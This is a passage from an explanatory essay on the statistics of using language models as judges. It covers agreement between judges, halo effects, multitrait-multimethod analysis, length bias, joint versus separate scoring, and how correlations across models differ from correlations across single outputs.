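| Innovation | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

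The lack of agreement in the last row is surprising because the specificity ratio is explicitly defined as the number of names, dates, amounts of money and similar items divided by the number of words. The median number of items found per call ranged from 12 to 100 across models, and the models' word totals ranged from about a tenth of the true count to more than double it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word count, the average correlation rose to 0.47. The models could not apply the definition accurately, so its precision did not produce agreement.

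Other disagreements came from how the models scored the same evidence, not from counting. In a 2024 call, managers of the retailer Best Buy talked about tariffs, which the rubric listed as an example of political risk. OpenAI's model cited that discussion and gave the call 0.75 for political risk. Alibaba's model Qwen cited it too, but gave the call 0.00.

Boustanifar and Mansouri also divided the variance of the scores. On average, 34.4% came from differences between calls on which the models agreed, 33.4% from some models scoring higher than others overall, and 32.2% from models departing from the shared pattern on particular calls. Correlations ignore differences in level, so the relevant figure is the first part as a share of the first and third combined, which is 34.4 out of 66.6, or about 52%. The third part includes both noise and lasting differences in how models read a text, which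 can't be separated because each model scored each call only once.

Newer models agreed more closely but still differed. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls with the September 2026 versions of OpenAI's and Google's models. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment, from 0.68 to 0.73 for management clarity and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio. Averaging the scores of all seven original models helped more. The averaged scores ranked calls with a reliability of at least 0.80 on ten of the thirteen measures, but the reliability of their levels reached 0.80 on only five.

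One judge's scores on two different rubrics can correlate more closely than two judges' scores on the same rubric. The first correlation is 0.80 in the invented example, while the second is typically 0.52 in the figures above. The 0.80 is invented, but the migraine study found a similar rank correlation of 0.77 between neurologists' ratings of accuracy and overall quality on a different task.

### Is disagreement between judges noise?

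If 0.52 were the reliability of both rubrics, the corrected correlation between A and B would be 0.80 / 0.52 = 1.54, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Industrial psychologists who study supervisors' ratings of employees have disagreed sharply about whether agreement between judges is a measure of reliability at all.

Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled earlier studies and found that two supervisors' ratings of the same employee's overall performance correlated 0.52 on average, by coincidence the same figure as for the seven models. In every comparison, raters agreed less with each other than with themselves. Researchers often use such figures to correct the correlation between ratings and, say, hiring test scores. Dividing by the square root of 0.52 raises the correlation by 39%, so it matters whether the correction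 is legitimate.

In *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, Murphy and DeShon (2000) argued that agreement between raters can be higher or lower than the true reliability, because supervisors differ from one another in systematic ways and Spearman's formula deals with random error. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that agreement between raters does provide an index of reliability. They said the opposing argument leads to the "radical conclusion" that the standard models of measurement could not be used for job ratings or for the field's other measures. In a rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics* (2000), Murphy and DeShon answered that their critics were defending assumptions the field had moved beyond, chiefly that raters are parallel tests, meaning interchangeable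 versions of one instrument.

The evidence from language models favours Murphy and DeShon on the factual point. A model that counts 12 items where another counts 100, or that gives tariffs a zero for political risk, is applying the rubric differently, and a second run would probably give much the same result. Still, a lasting difference between judges can be unwanted. Boustanifar and Mansouri found no sign that earnings calls on which the models disagreed were followed by more disagreement among analysts or investors, as might be expected if the models were picking up real ambiguity in what managers said. Anyone who wants scores that don't depend on the choice of judge has good reason to count such differences as error.

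For rubrics A and B, the way the scores were produced matters more than the dispute. A hiring test does not share a supervisor's quirks, so those quirks lower its correlation with the supervisor's ratings, and correcting for them at least addresses a real loss. But the same judge scores both rubrics A and B. If that judge consistently favors confident prose, this preference may well push both scores in the same direction and raise their correlation. Dividing by the agreement between judges would then correct for a loss that never occurred, which is how the impossible value of 1.54 arises.

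The correction works if the reliability estimate includes the same noise that lowers the correlation between the two sets of scores. When one judge applies both rubrics, the evaluator needs that judge's reliability, measured over repeated runs and reworded rubrics. When one judge scores A and another scores B, the evaluator needs the agreement between judges. If those scores correlate at 0.47, and two judges agree at 0.52 on each rubric, the corrected correlation is 0.47 / 0.52, or 0.90.

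## How much of the correlation comes from the judge?

Correcting for noise raised the estimated correlation between rubrics A and B from 0.80 to 0.94. But a judge's habits can inflate the correlation, making two rubrics look more alike than they are. Rescoring the answers with the same judge doesn't expose these habits, because the judge repeats them and the reliability of 0.85 includes them as repeatable variance.

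The best-known of these habits is the halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression of something affects separate ratings of its parts. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 after studying army officers' ratings of their subordinates. Ratings of physique, intelligence, leadership and character correlated more strongly, and more evenly, than he thought the qualities themselves could. An officer who thought well of a man tended to rate him well on everything. Similarly, a language model that finds an answer polished may give it extra points for accuracy as well as clarity.

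Halo is one form of common-method variance, the variance two measures share because of how they were collected rather than because their constructs are related. Using one judge for both rubrics or asking for both scores in one prompt can produce it.

Halo makes rubrics look redundant, so removing it helps an author who wants to show that the rubrics differ. But a correlation of 0.80 from a single judge doesn't show how much of it comes from the answers and how much from the judge.

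### Adding a second judge

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. In the invented example, the traits are whatever A and B measure, and the methods are judges. Suppose a language model from another developer also scores the 200 answers on both rubrics.

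| | Judge 1, A | Judge 1, B | Judge 2, A | Judge 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, A | 0.85 | | | |
| Judge 1, B | 0.80 | 0.85 | | |
| Judge 2, A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | |
| Judge 2, B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The 0.85s on the diagonal are the correlations between each judge's first and second scoring. Scores from one judge on the two rubrics correlate at 0.80, scores from two judges on the same rubric at 0.45, and scores that differ in both judge and rubric at 0.40.

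Campbell and Fiske wanted the correlation between two methods measuring the same trait to exceed the correlation between different traits measured by different methods. The example only just passes, with 0.45 against 0.40. They also wanted it to exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method, and the example fails badly, with 0.45 against 0.80. In this example, two scores correlate much more strongly when they share a judge than when they share a rubric.

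We can also use the correlations to divide up the variance in scores if we assume that each score is a sum of uncorrelated parts, and that each part has the same variance for both judges and both rubrics.

1. Scores from different judges on different rubrics share only what both judges see under both rubrics. Their correlation is 0.40, so this part, which can provisionally be called quality, makes up 40% of the variance.
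2. One judge's scores on the two rubrics share quality and also that judge's general impression of the answer. The impression is therefore 0.80 − 0.40, or 40%.
3. Two judges' scores on the same rubric share quality and whatever is specific to the rubric. The rubric-specific part is 0.45 − 0.40, or 5%.
4. These parts add up to 85%, which matches the reliability. The remaining 15% is noise.

On these numbers, half of the correlation of 0.80 comes from the judge.

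The 5% is consistent with the earlier estimate that about 10% of the variance in B is rubric-specific. The 5% is what B adds if we treat what the two rubrics share as a common source. The 10% is the repeatable variance in B that a noise-free score on A would not predict. That score misses the 5% unique to B, and it misses almost another 5% because A has its own unique part, which makes it an imperfect guide to what the rubrics share.

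In real data, the judge's general impression and the rubric as other judges interpret it would rarely account for all the repeatable variance. Some is usually left over because a judge interprets one particular rubric in its own way, as one model did with tariffs in the earnings-call study.

A second judge also changes the corrected correlation, from 0.94 with a single judge to 0.89 (0.40 divided by 0.45). The change can be much larger, depending on how well the judges agree. In every row of the next table, a single judge's scores on A and B correlate at 0.80 and have a reliability of 0.85.

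| Same rubric, different judges | Different rubrics, different judges | Quality | Judge's impression | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 80% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 0.65 | 0.60 | 60% | 20% | 0.92 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 40% | 40% | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 15% | 65% | 0.75 |

Someone with only one judge could not tell these rows apart.

With 200 answers, the gap between 0.45 and 0.40 looks too small to trust, since the 95% interval for the 0.45 alone runs from 0.33 to 0.55. A sharper check subtracts each answer's score on B from its score on A, separately for each judge. The judge's general impression and the answer's quality affect both scores equally, so they cancel, leaving only rubric-specific variance and noise. In the example, the difference has a variance of 0.40 (in units of one score's variance), of which 0.10 is rubric-specific and common to both judges, so the two judges'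 differences should correlate 0.25. The 95% interval for that correlation is 0.12 to 0.38, which excludes zero, so the judges agree weakly but detectably about which answers are more accurate than they are useful.

Averaging the judges' scores is a poor way to detect halo because it removes noise along with halo. The correlation between A and B would rise even as the judges' separate impressions cancelled out. It would go from 0.80 to 0.83 with two judges and approach 0.89 with many.

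### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analyses in advance, then audited twelve language models for halo by having them score 2,377 student essays. The essays were 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 essays in English. For each ENEM essay, a judge gave five sub-scores in a single response, one for each of the exam's official competencies.

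The average correlation between a judge's sub-scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. These figures include real correlation between skills as well as halo, the correlation added by the judge. Students who write good sentences often argue well too, and the human graders' sub-scores correlated 0.64. To separate the two, Sunkavalli used a statistical model that predicts each sub-score from the essay's overall level, the judge's harshness and the difficulty of the competency. Residual halo is the average correlation between the differences that remain when the predicted sub-scores are subtracted from the actual ones. It averaged 0.26 across the twelve judges, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

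On roughly the same scale, the invented example has a residual halo of about 0.67, because the judge's impression accounts for 40 of the 60 percentage points of variance left after quality is removed. That is well above the worst judge in the audit. With a residual halo of 0.26, a correlation of 0.80 would mean that about 73% of each score's variance came from quality and 7% from impression. In the audit, leaving aside differences in harshness, about 18% of the variance in total ENEM scores came from individual judges' lasting views of particular essays and topics, which is between the 7% and 40% figures. So an impression share of 40% is a bad case, and it depends on two judges agreeing at only 0.45.

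The comparison with people is less settled. Sunkavalli had planned to compare the judges with trained raters who had scored two of the English essay sets. Those raters' residual halo was close to zero on one set (0.00 to 0.07) and 0.26 on the other, for an average of 0.15, so the judges appeared to be worse. But they had scored different essays, in a different language, on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same two sets on the same traits as the raters and put everyone into one statistical model. The result reversed:

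| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

One of the two raters showed at least as much halo as every judge. The raters' halo figures had risen sharply just because they were modelled together with the judges, so residual halo can't be compared across studies. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison only after seeing the first and regards the question as unresolved. The evidence does at least show that halo isn't peculiar to machines.

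The largest effect the audit found was in how harshly the judges scored. On ENEM essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human reference, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. Correlation with human scores did not reveal this difference, because it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges.

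A judge's harshness doesn't affect the correlation between two rubrics if that judge scores everything, but it does matter when an evaluator splits the work between judges. The 219-point gap between the most lenient and harshest judges is about 1.2 standard deviations of the human scores. Suppose the most lenient judge scores half of the answers on both rubrics, the harshest judge scores the other half, and the evaluator pools the results. Scores on two unrelated rubrics would correlate about 0.26, because the harsh judge gives lower scores on both. A true correlation of 0.80 would become 0.85.

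### One response or two?

In Sunkavalli's audit, each judge wrote all five sub-scores in a single response. This can inflate the correlation because a language model's output depends on the text it has already written. If a judge has just written 85 for accuracy, that number can influence its score for usefulness. The two scores can also share noise. If that noise correlated 0.50, it alone would add 0.15 × 0.50, or about 0.08, to the correlation between A and B.

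*Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge answers about images, had judges compare two answers on several criteria, either one at a time or all together. Judging all the criteria together made some models, most clearly GPT-4o, worse at following each one. The paper attributes this to judges being more likely to prefer the same answer on every criterion when they judge in a single pass. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini missed that the criteria favored different answers. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order of the criteria also shifted scores for stories judged on six criteria and for summaries judged on four.

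*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measures how often a judge's verdict on one checklist item changes when other items are present. The paper calls each item a "rubric" and this effect "interference". The judges assessed medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which each conversation has its own checklist, first judging each item alone and then all items in one pass. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, about 89% of individual verdicts matched. Every verdict matched in only 36% of conversations, because a conversation can have up to ten items and a single changed verdict prevents a complete match.

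The interference was greater when the judge scored each of three skills from 1 to 5, a setup closer to rubrics A and B. Only 70% of Qwen3-32B's scores matched between the two ways of asking. Randomness explains little of this, because the models gave the same answer at least 98% of the time when the same request was repeated. The experiment shows that joint scoring changes the scores, but not that it inflates their correlation, because it measured how often verdicts changed and not whether they moved closer together.

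In Sunkavalli's test of separate calls, six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 essays with one call per competency. The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with a drop for five of the six judges. The test was small and added after the main study, but it used the same essays and the same measure of halo. About half of the halo remained, as expected, because the same model still read the same essay and could form the same impression of it each time.

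Separate calls don't necessarily make the scores more accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of AI answers in seven languages, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and tested twelve judges against them. Giving each criterion its own call lowered agreement with the humans by only 0.2 points out of 100 on average, but by 3.0 points when the judges also had to explain their verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still had language models judge one criterion at a time in its main experiments, following earlier advice that this avoids halo.

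The small effect on agreement with humans is compatible with Sunkavalli's result. A judge that gets 10% of answers wrong on each of rubrics A and B is equally accurate whether its mistakes fall on the same answers or different ones, but the two sets of scores will correlate more strongly if the mistakes fall on the same answers. An evaluator who only wants accurate scores may have no reason to pay for the extra calls, but one who wants to interpret the correlation between two rubrics does.

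### When the criteria merge

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme figures. It uses Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions in which a judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's. Each of four judges assessed correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all in one response. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. One would expect at least completeness and conciseness to correlate less strongly, since adding material helps the first and can hurt the second.

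The judge's instructions may have contributed to the correlation. They told the judge that short answers typically score higher on correctness, and repeated the remark word for word under conciseness. A judge that followed both hints would make the two scores more correlated, whatever it thought of the answers.

Feuer and colleagues also checked how well the five criteria explain the overall verdict, using a regression that allowed for curves and for interactions between criteria. The verdicts left unexplained a share of variance that depended heavily on the judge:

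| Judge | Variance in the overall verdict that the criteria leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71% to 90% |

These two findings are hard to reconcile. If one general impression drove all five criteria, it should also drive the overall verdict, and the criteria should then predict that verdict well. They roughly do for GPT-4o-mini but not for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Missing data may be part of the reason, because the software could not extract DeepSeek's scores in 13% to 17% of judgments in the first two of the benchmark's settings and recorded "no preference" instead. It may also matter whether Feuer and colleagues correlated single comparisons or the averages of whole models, which they do not specify, because averages usually correlate more strongly. The 0.93 correlation is therefore good evidence that these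 criteria did not produce five separate rankings, but weak evidence about how much the halo effect influenced any one judgment.

They also scored some criteria in isolation. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same, and they concluded that the problems did not come from scoring everything at once. A stable ranking doesn't establish that, because the correlations between criteria could have fallen a good deal without reordering the models.

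All four judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models are much more capable. The closest newer test is in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026), though it uses a different task. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, two open models with about 27 billion parameters each, scored 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each criterion. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated the same summaries.

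Haldar and colleagues measured how similar the scores on the four criteria were with Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. The average alpha over the six pairs of criteria was 0.45 for the crowd workers, 0.05 for the experts, 0.10 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen. On this measure, the two models separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, and the crowd workers separated them much less.

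Unlike correlation, though, alpha is affected by differences in average score. If a judge is much stricter about fluency than about consistency, alpha between the two can be negative even if the same summaries do best on both. The study shows this effect when comparing Gemma with the experts on fluency. Gemma was far harsher, so its scores had an alpha of −0.38 with theirs despite a positive rank correlation of 0.25. The low averages therefore don't imply that the models' scores on different criteria were uncorrelated. The models also didn't separate the criteria in the way the experts did. Gemma's most similar pair was coherence and fluency (0.53), which the experts rated almost independently (−0.17).

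Haldar and colleagues also used a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of simpler features. For each criterion, they selected the features that were active more often on summaries the experts had rated highly, or more often on those rated poorly. They did this separately on two random halves of the data to see how much the selection varied by chance. For Gemma, the sets from the two halves overlapped by 86% when the criterion was the same and by 62% when it was different. For Qwen, the figures were 83% and 40%. So the models' internal states contain information that distinguishes the criteria, along with a lot that the criteria share. Some of the difference in overlap could come from the selection itself, since the expert ratings used to pick the features also differ between criteria.

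Newer judges with a separate prompt for each criterion seem to do better than the judges in Arena-Hard Auto. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the separate prompts, because Haldar and colleagues did not score all the criteria in one response.

### Length and other features that both rubrics reward

A second judge reveals an impression specific to one judge but not a bias that both share. If both models score long answers higher, this will raise all the correlations in the matrix, including the 0.40 between different judges on different rubrics, and the calculation will count the shared bias as quality.

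The effect of a single feature is easy to compute. Suppose the length of an answer correlates 0.50 with its score on A and 0.50 with its score on B. Length then contributes 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 to the correlation between them. To find the correlation among answers of equal length, subtract this contribution and divide by the variance that length leaves in each score:

(0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.73.

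Even a strong shared preference for length would therefore explain only a modest part of a correlation of 0.80. To explain all of it, length would have to correlate at about 0.89 with both scores. If length affects the rubrics unequally, it contributes less. For example, correlations of 0.50 and 0.10 would add 0.05.

Ten of the twelve judges tested by Mikhailov and colleagues chose the longer answer more often than humans did. The average was 64.9% of comparisons, against 60.2% for the humans. For overall quality, the judges' excess was 9 percentage points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, and zero when the lengths were similar. The excess was 6.5 points for naturalness but 1.4 for relevance, which limits how much a preference for length can add to the correlation between those two criteria. Longer answers may also contain more information, so the comparison can't isolate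 a preference for length itself.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports that, across the 25 models, the judges' average ratings of verbosity correlated 0.87 with word count, while human raters' correlated only 0.44. The judges, unlike the humans, apparently reduced verbosity to length. But for responsiveness, a rubric closer to general helpfulness, the judges' ratings were almost unrelated to length and formatting, with correlations of at most 0.16 over single samples.

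Surface features in general can predict many verdicts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that saw only the surface form of the answers and tested them on five public sets of labelled comparisons. The predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67% of the human votes in the benchmark MT-Bench. So people's verdicts also follow surface form, or something that goes with it, and a human judge is not automatically a clean comparison.

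A second language model is a worse check on the first. The five best judges in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement). When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%. Choosing a second judge from a different developer, as in the invented example, helps little, because judges from the same model family agreed with each other hardly more than judges from different families did.

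Adding a human expert would show how much of the 40% is shared only by models. If the expert's scores on A correlated with the models' scores on B at 0.30 instead of 0.40, about 10 of the 40 points would come from something the two models share with each other but not with the expert.

### Are good answers simply good?

However, good answers are often good in several ways. A model that understands a subject will usually get the facts right and explain them clearly, and a wrong answer is not much use to anyone. Psychologists call this true halo. A correlation of 0.80 might therefore reflect real differences among the 200 answers, with no judging error.

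The objection is right that a large part of the correlation reflects real differences in quality. In the essay audit, human graders' sub-scores were as strongly correlated as those of many of the judges. When Sunkavalli used a model to filter out each essay's overall level, more than half of the correlation disappeared for the typical judge. We should expect high raw correlations between two rubrics when competent judges score work that varies a lot in quality.

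In the summary study, experts and crowd workers rated the same 1,600 summaries. The crowd's scores correlated on all six pairs of criteria, while the experts' scores correlated on only two, so some of the crowd's consistency must have come from the crowd workers rather than the summaries. Qualities also sometimes conflict. In 225 of the 2,205 comparisons that Mikhailov and colleagues collected, about 10%, the annotators preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. That share would probably have been higher if the annotators had declared fewer ties, which made up 95% of the judgments on safety and 72% of those on truthfulness.

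An answer that really is both accurate and useful should look that way to both judges, so in the multitrait-multimethod matrix, true halo falls into the 40% that the example calls quality. The other 40% is harder to interpret. The calculation attributes it to the first judge's general impression, but the matrix shows only that one judge sees something under both rubrics that the other judge does not. Suppose the first judge notices that a medical answer recommends a dangerous dose and marks it down on accuracy and usefulness. If the second judge misses the mistake, the calculation will count the first judge's insight as a general impression.

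Having experts score the same 200 answers on both rubrics can settle whether the first judge's impression is only a matter of taste. If it is, the experts' scores should correlate about equally with both judges' scores. If they correlate 0.70 with the first judge's and 0.45 with the second's, much of the supposed impression is quality that the second judge overlooked.

If A and B correlate because the judge confuses them, using a different judge or scoring each rubric in a separate call may reduce the correlation on the same answers. If they correlate because every accurate answer in the collection is also useful, changing the judge won't help. The evaluator would need different answers, including some that are correct but useless and some that are clear but wrong.

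## Does a correlation across models carry over to single outputs?

Evaluators usually collect answers from several models. Suppose the 200 answers in the invented example came from ten language models that each answered the same 20 questions. The correlation of 0.80 across all 200 answers then reflects both whether models that do well on rubric A also do well on rubric B, and whether, among one model's answers, those that score high on A also score high on B. Either relation can be strong while the other is absent, so a correlation across models may not hold for single answers.

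### Two correlations in one number

A model-level correlation uses each model's average score on each rubric, so ten models supply ten points. An output-level correlation uses the scores of single answers. The pooled output-level correlation covers all 200 answers, whichever model wrote them, and it splits into two parts:

1. Write an answer's distance from the overall mean as its model's distance from the overall mean plus the answer's distance from its model's average. Do this for both rubrics.
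2. The correlation is the average product of the distances on A and on B, divided by both standard deviations. Multiplying out gives four products.
3. Two of the four pair a model's distance on one rubric with an answer's distance on the other. They average to zero, because the answers' distances from their own model's average cancel out.
4. This leaves one product of model distances and one product of answer distances.

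The result is

pooled r = √(a × b) × r between models + √((1 − a) × (1 − b)) × r within models,

where a and b are the shares of the variance in A and in B that lie between models.

Suppose 60% of the variance in both scores lies between models, the model averages are perfectly correlated, and the two scores are unrelated within every model. The pooled correlation is then 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60. Accurate answers would tend to be more useful across all 200 answers, but for someone who uses only one of the ten models, an accurate answer would be no more likely to be useful than an inaccurate one.

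Very different combinations can produce the 0.80 in the invented example:

| Share of variance between models | Correlation of model averages | Correlation within a model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the rubrics agree perfectly about the models, but their scores for a single model's answers are unrelated. In the last row, they rank each model's answers identically but disagree about the models, which could happen if one rubric rewarded a developer's house style.

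The sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), used this relation to warn against inferring things about people from correlations between group averages. Across nine regions of the United States in 1930, the percentage of Black residents correlated 0.946 with the illiteracy rate, but across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. For immigrants, the two correlations had opposite signs. Foreign-born people were more often illiterate than native-born people (9.9% against 3.1%), a correlation of 0.118 across individuals. Across regions, the correlation was −0.619, because immigrants tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate.

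Robinson used the formula to show that the group correlation is larger than the individual one whenever the correlation within groups is no larger than the correlation in the whole population, a condition he thought usually held. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a health study that relied on county averages, shows that the two can even have opposite signs. In its example of sixteen invented people in four groups, the group averages on two variables correlate 0.998, while the individual values correlate −0.07.

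Two rubrics could be positively correlated across models but negatively correlated across a single model's outputs. For example, one rubric might score thoroughness and the other brevity. Better models may score higher on both, because they include what matters and leave out the rest. Within any one model, though, the longer answers are probably more thorough and less brief.

Averaging also strengthens model-level correlations by removing noise and the quirks of single answers. Suppose only 10% of the variance in each score lies between models, the models' true averages correlate perfectly, and scores within a model correlate at 0.30. The pooled correlation across all answers is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37, but with 500 answers per model, the observed averages would correlate at about 0.99. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic metrics for generated text, found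 across studies that metrics match human ratings better for whole systems than for single sentences, and averaging is one reason.

Besides pooling and averaging, researchers who test such metrics can use a sample-level correlation. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), which tests models on filling gaps in stories, defines one that correlates the scores of all the models on each test item, then averages the results over items. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) found that any two ways of computing the correlation ranked the metrics differently.

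Sample-level correlation compares different models' answers to the same question, so it still includes differences in general ability. An evaluator can remove these by subtracting each model's average on each rubric from its answers' scores and correlating what remains. A hard question can also lower every model's scores on both rubrics, so subtracting each question's average as well removes the effect of difficulty.

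### Why model averages rise together

Models' average scores correlate on almost any pair of tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, computed rank correlations between about 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A halo effect is unlikely to explain this, because many of these benchmarks check answers against a known result.

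A correlation of 0.80 between the ten models' averages on rubrics A and B would be about typical for two benchmarks of the same kind, and not far above the typical figure for benchmarks of different kinds. A maths test and a coding test measure different things, however strongly models' scores on them correlate. So a high model-level correlation is weak evidence that two rubrics are redundant.

Other collections of scores show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac in which the scores of 591 models on twelve tests correlated 0.73 on average. *One Capability or Many?* adds that the number of further factors researchers find depends as much on their rule for keeping a factor as on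 the data.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine the variation in AI models' scores that the main factor leaves unexplained, with data behind an index that combined 39 benchmarks. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the one that captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights on the benchmarks were all positive and fairly even, so it measures general capability.

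The next component was barely larger than the analysis would find in random data. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the most similar models, which may have strengthened the shared pattern. It has since expanded the index to 59 benchmarks and now reports results for 264 models.

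Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers invest in all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

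The Claude component is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without extra investment. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, but notes that such training might still generalise well. One could test this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data follow general capability. Such a benchmark is hard to find because outsiders do not know what the models saw in training.

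Accuracy and usefulness can rise together across models without any overlap between the rubrics, so the correlation alone doesn't show that they overlap. If the correlation is deep, it holds even when the rubrics measure entirely different qualities. If it is contingent, it exists because developers currently work on both, and it could fall if one developer started training for usefulness alone.

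### What remains without model size and release date

Later and larger models tend to do better on everything, so the correlation between two benchmarks depends largely on which models are included. Epoch AI gives this caveat about its own benchmark correlations. METR's Time Horizons covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Some of the correlations also rest on very few models, because the analysis required only five shared models per pair of benchmarks.

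Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate model size from ability using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks that both involve recalling attributes from lists. The lowest, 0.11, was between a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars.

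Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each task score from model size, measured by number of parameters. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. After Kearns subtracted these predictions from the scores, the average correlation between tasks was 0.48, so size accounts for part of the correlation, but most of it remains. Parameter count misses other things that make a model better in general, such as its training data, so the 0.48 may still reflect a good deal of general ability.

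Without model size included, a standard factor analysis of the same scores found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Size explained 47% of the variance in models' scores on this factor (R² = 0.474). Kearns concluded that the supposed general ability is largely a proxy for scale. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and allows for S-shaped relations, the dominant factor split into three factors that explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

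The reason for that break-up is less clear than Kearns's conclusion suggests. When Kearns allowed for the S-shape but not for size, the three factors held 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when size was included. The S-shape adjustment therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The three factors also still followed size, with R² between 0.38 and 0.55. Kearns makes no causal claim, and all 19 tasks were multiple-choice puzzles, so the result may not hold for open-ended answers scored by rubrics. The result still suggests that a factor named "general ability" or "quality" can partly reflect something an evaluator could have looked up, such as model size.

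Release date has a similar effect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, a linear time trend explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance in the raw scores and 77% after Krakauer subtracted the time trends. This corresponds to a drop in the average correlation between benchmarks from about 0.87 to 0.71. (Krakauer gives the starting figure as 0.82, which matches the average for a different set of eight benchmarks.) Models that scored above the time trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others too.

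Krakauer also subtracted the first component itself, and the average correlation between the five benchmarks became −0.24. The paper interprets the negative correlations as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one, but arithmetic accounts for their average. Once the shared component is removed, a model's five remaining scores must roughly sum to zero, and five quantities of equal variance that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive may still be informative, such as mathematics and graduate-level science, at 0.59.

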